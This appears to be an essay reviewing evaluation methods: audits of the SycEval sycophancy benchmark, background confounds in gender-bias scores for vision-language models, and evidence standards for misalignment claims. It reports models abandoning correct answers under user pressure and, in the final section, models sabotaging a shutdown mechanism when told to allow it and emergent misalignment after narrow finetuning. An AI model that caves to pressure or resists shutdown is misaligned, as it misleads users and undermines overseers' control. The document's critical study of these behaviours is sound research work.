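Shapira and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge a change of answer by the evidence the model had, not by whether the new answer is correct. A model that changes its answer only because a user objects has done so without a reason, even if the new answer is right. On this view, the matched cases should differ in the strength of the evidence. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) takes this approach, adding unsupported pressure, a supporting text or both to the same question. It scores giving in to the pressure as sycophancy and ignoring the text as stubbornness.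 However, the texts contradict the facts by design, so some of the "stubborn" answers are true.

### The audit of SycEval

SycEval, a 2025 benchmark by Fanous and colleagues, counts changes from wrong answers to right ones as sycophancy, as well as changes from right to wrong. *PARROT* (2025) summarises SycEval's main result as about 58% sycophancy, most of it changes from wrong to right. The overall figure is therefore a poor measure of how often models abandon correct answers. *FIGS* (2026) examined 40 responses that SycEval's method had flagged as sycophantic and found that nine were valid corrections.

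SycEval also compared objections made before and after the model answers. On mathematics questions, the sycophancy rate was 61.75% when the objection came before the answer and 56.52% when it came after, a gap that SycEval attributed to timing. There was no significant difference on medical questions. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues noticed in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) that the two versions also differed in another way.

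A user can object to an answer just by saying it is wrong, but an objection written before the model answers has to include a proposed answer. SycEval has four levels of objection. The first is a bare objection, and the next three add, in turn, a claim of expertise, a made-up justification and a fake citation. Objections that came before the model's answer named an answer of their own at every level, while those that came after it did so only at the two stronger levels.

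Gupta, Jindal and colleagues added the missing version, an objection that comes after the model's answer and names an alternative. Comparing it with SycEval's late objection isolates the effect of naming an alternative, and comparing it with the early one isolates the effect of timing. They measured the follow rate, the share of responses that match the answer the user favours, whether or not that answer is right. In the table, a positive timing effect means that models followed the user more when the objection came first, as SycEval had reported.

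| Model and format | Effect of naming | Effect of timing, both naming an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 points | −33.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

The timing effect reversed in three of the five conditions. The free-form results average over all four levels. For Llama, naming an answer added 49.5 points at the weakest level and 47.5 at the next, but only a few at the two stronger levels, where SycEval's late objection already named one. This is strong evidence that naming caused the difference, because the effect nearly disappears where the templates no longer differ.

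The follow rate still combines harmful and useful changes. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues also report the two directions separately and advise other evaluators to do the same. These are the multiple-choice results for the two Qwen models.

| Model and objection | Gave up a right answer | Accepted a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, late, no answer named | 18.5% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, late, answer named | 43.5% | 77.8% |
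| Qwen2.5-3B, early, answer named | 24.6% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, late, no answer named | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, late, answer named | 1.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, early, answer named | 6.9% | 79.9% |

Naming an answer made Qwen2.5-3B much more likely to abandon a right answer, but it had no such effect on Qwen3-4B, whose follow rate rose only because it accepted more right answers. Most of Qwen3-4B's positive timing effect also comes from accepting right answers. (For Qwen2.5-3B, averaging these rates over the 82 questions gives a timing effect of about −7 points, half the size of the main result, so the size of that reversal is uncertain.)

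The audit found a second confound in the placement of the instruction that tells the model how to format its reply. Moving it from the objection to the original question raised caving by 19.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 for Qwen3-4B, on the same 36 questions. The wording also changed slightly in that experiment. In the free-form version, where the wording stayed the same, the move lowered Llama's caving by 5.1 points and had no effect on Qwen3-4B. A benchmark with one fixed template could therefore favour one model over another by accident.

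The five conditions involve only three small open models. Llama reversed in both formats and Qwen3-4B in neither, so the result comes from two of the three models. SycEval had tested proprietary models, which Gupta, Jindal and colleagues couldn't afford to include. They don't claim to know how much of SycEval's original gap came from naming. The audit shows that SycEval's comparison couldn't isolate timing, but the effect of timing on the models SycEval tested remains unknown.

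### Gender-bias scores that depend on the background

Some tests of gender bias show a model photographs of men and women and ask, for example, whether the person could become a teacher. The bias score is the difference between the shares of "yes" answers for men and for women. A model that always answers "unsure" gets a perfect score of zero. A more capable model's score can be distorted because the men and women in the photographs also tend to appear in different surroundings.

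*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* measured this in four widely used collections. A classifier given only a list of the objects in each photograph predicted the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then changed features other than gender. Blacking out a tenth of the objects shifted the bias score of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, by 20.1% on average. Slightly blurring the background shifted it by 166% on one collection. On another, blacking out objects moved Qwen2-VL from least biased to second most biased in the ranking of models.

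These percentages can exaggerate the effect when the original score is small. If the gap between men and women is one percentage point, a 100% shift is only one point. The researchers excluded gaps below half a point for this reason. The change in ranking is more worrying because someone might use these scores to choose a model.

The researchers give several reasons why such features can't all be removed. Nobody has labelled every colour and background, so nobody can balance them all. Removing everything that correlates with gender could also remove useful information, and artificially generated photographs bring in the biases of the model that made them. Besides publishing each model's sensitivity to such changes, they suggest a way to combine it with the bias score:

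combined score = bias × (1 + α × sensitivity)

In their example, a model with a bias of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a bias of 0.03 and a sensitivity of 50%. But with the sensitivities written as 0.1 and 0.5, the formula gives that ranking only if α is above 2. Reporting bias and sensitivity separately avoids an arbitrary choice of α.

### How much evidence a claim of misalignment needs

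Gupta, Nutter and colleagues argue that research on human-like misbehaviour in models often lacks the controls needed to support its conclusions. One of their examples is a study by Schlatter and colleagues, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when told to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that much of this apparent self-preservation came from ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

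Another example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave more widely. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues rescored the same responses with different judge models and cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a model on harmless but unusual data about unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.88% of its coherent responses counted as misaligned under the usual scoring. Researchers who find a similar rate after training on harmful examples need such a control before they can attribute the rate to the examples' harmfulness.

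They distinguish three kinds of claim, each of which needs different evidence:

- A behavioural claim describes what a model does under stated conditions.
- A functional claim is that the behaviour reliably has harmful effects, which requires testing across realistic situations and, where people are affected, with people.
- A causal claim explains why the behaviour occurs, which requires changing the suspected cause and ruling out alternatives.

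The main objection is that weaker evidence may justify acting when missing a real danger would do far more harm than a false alarm. Casper and colleagues point out that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. Risks from AI may be especially easy to neglect because they are new and hard to measure.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues accept much of this. They say behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring, incident reporting and outside evaluation, while stronger measures such as restricting deployment are easier to justify with functional evidence. But they object to presenting uncertain findings as settled, because this can divert limited resources from real problems and damage the field's credibility.

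The disagreement is therefore mostly about which actions are justified before the control results are available. High stakes lower the amount of evidence needed to act, but an uninformative result still isn't evidence. The precautionary argument also applies to tests that find nothing wrong. A model trained to resist users may look honest on a one-sided test and then ignore a doctor's valid correction. Precaution is a reason to include a few matched cases if they could reveal this problem.
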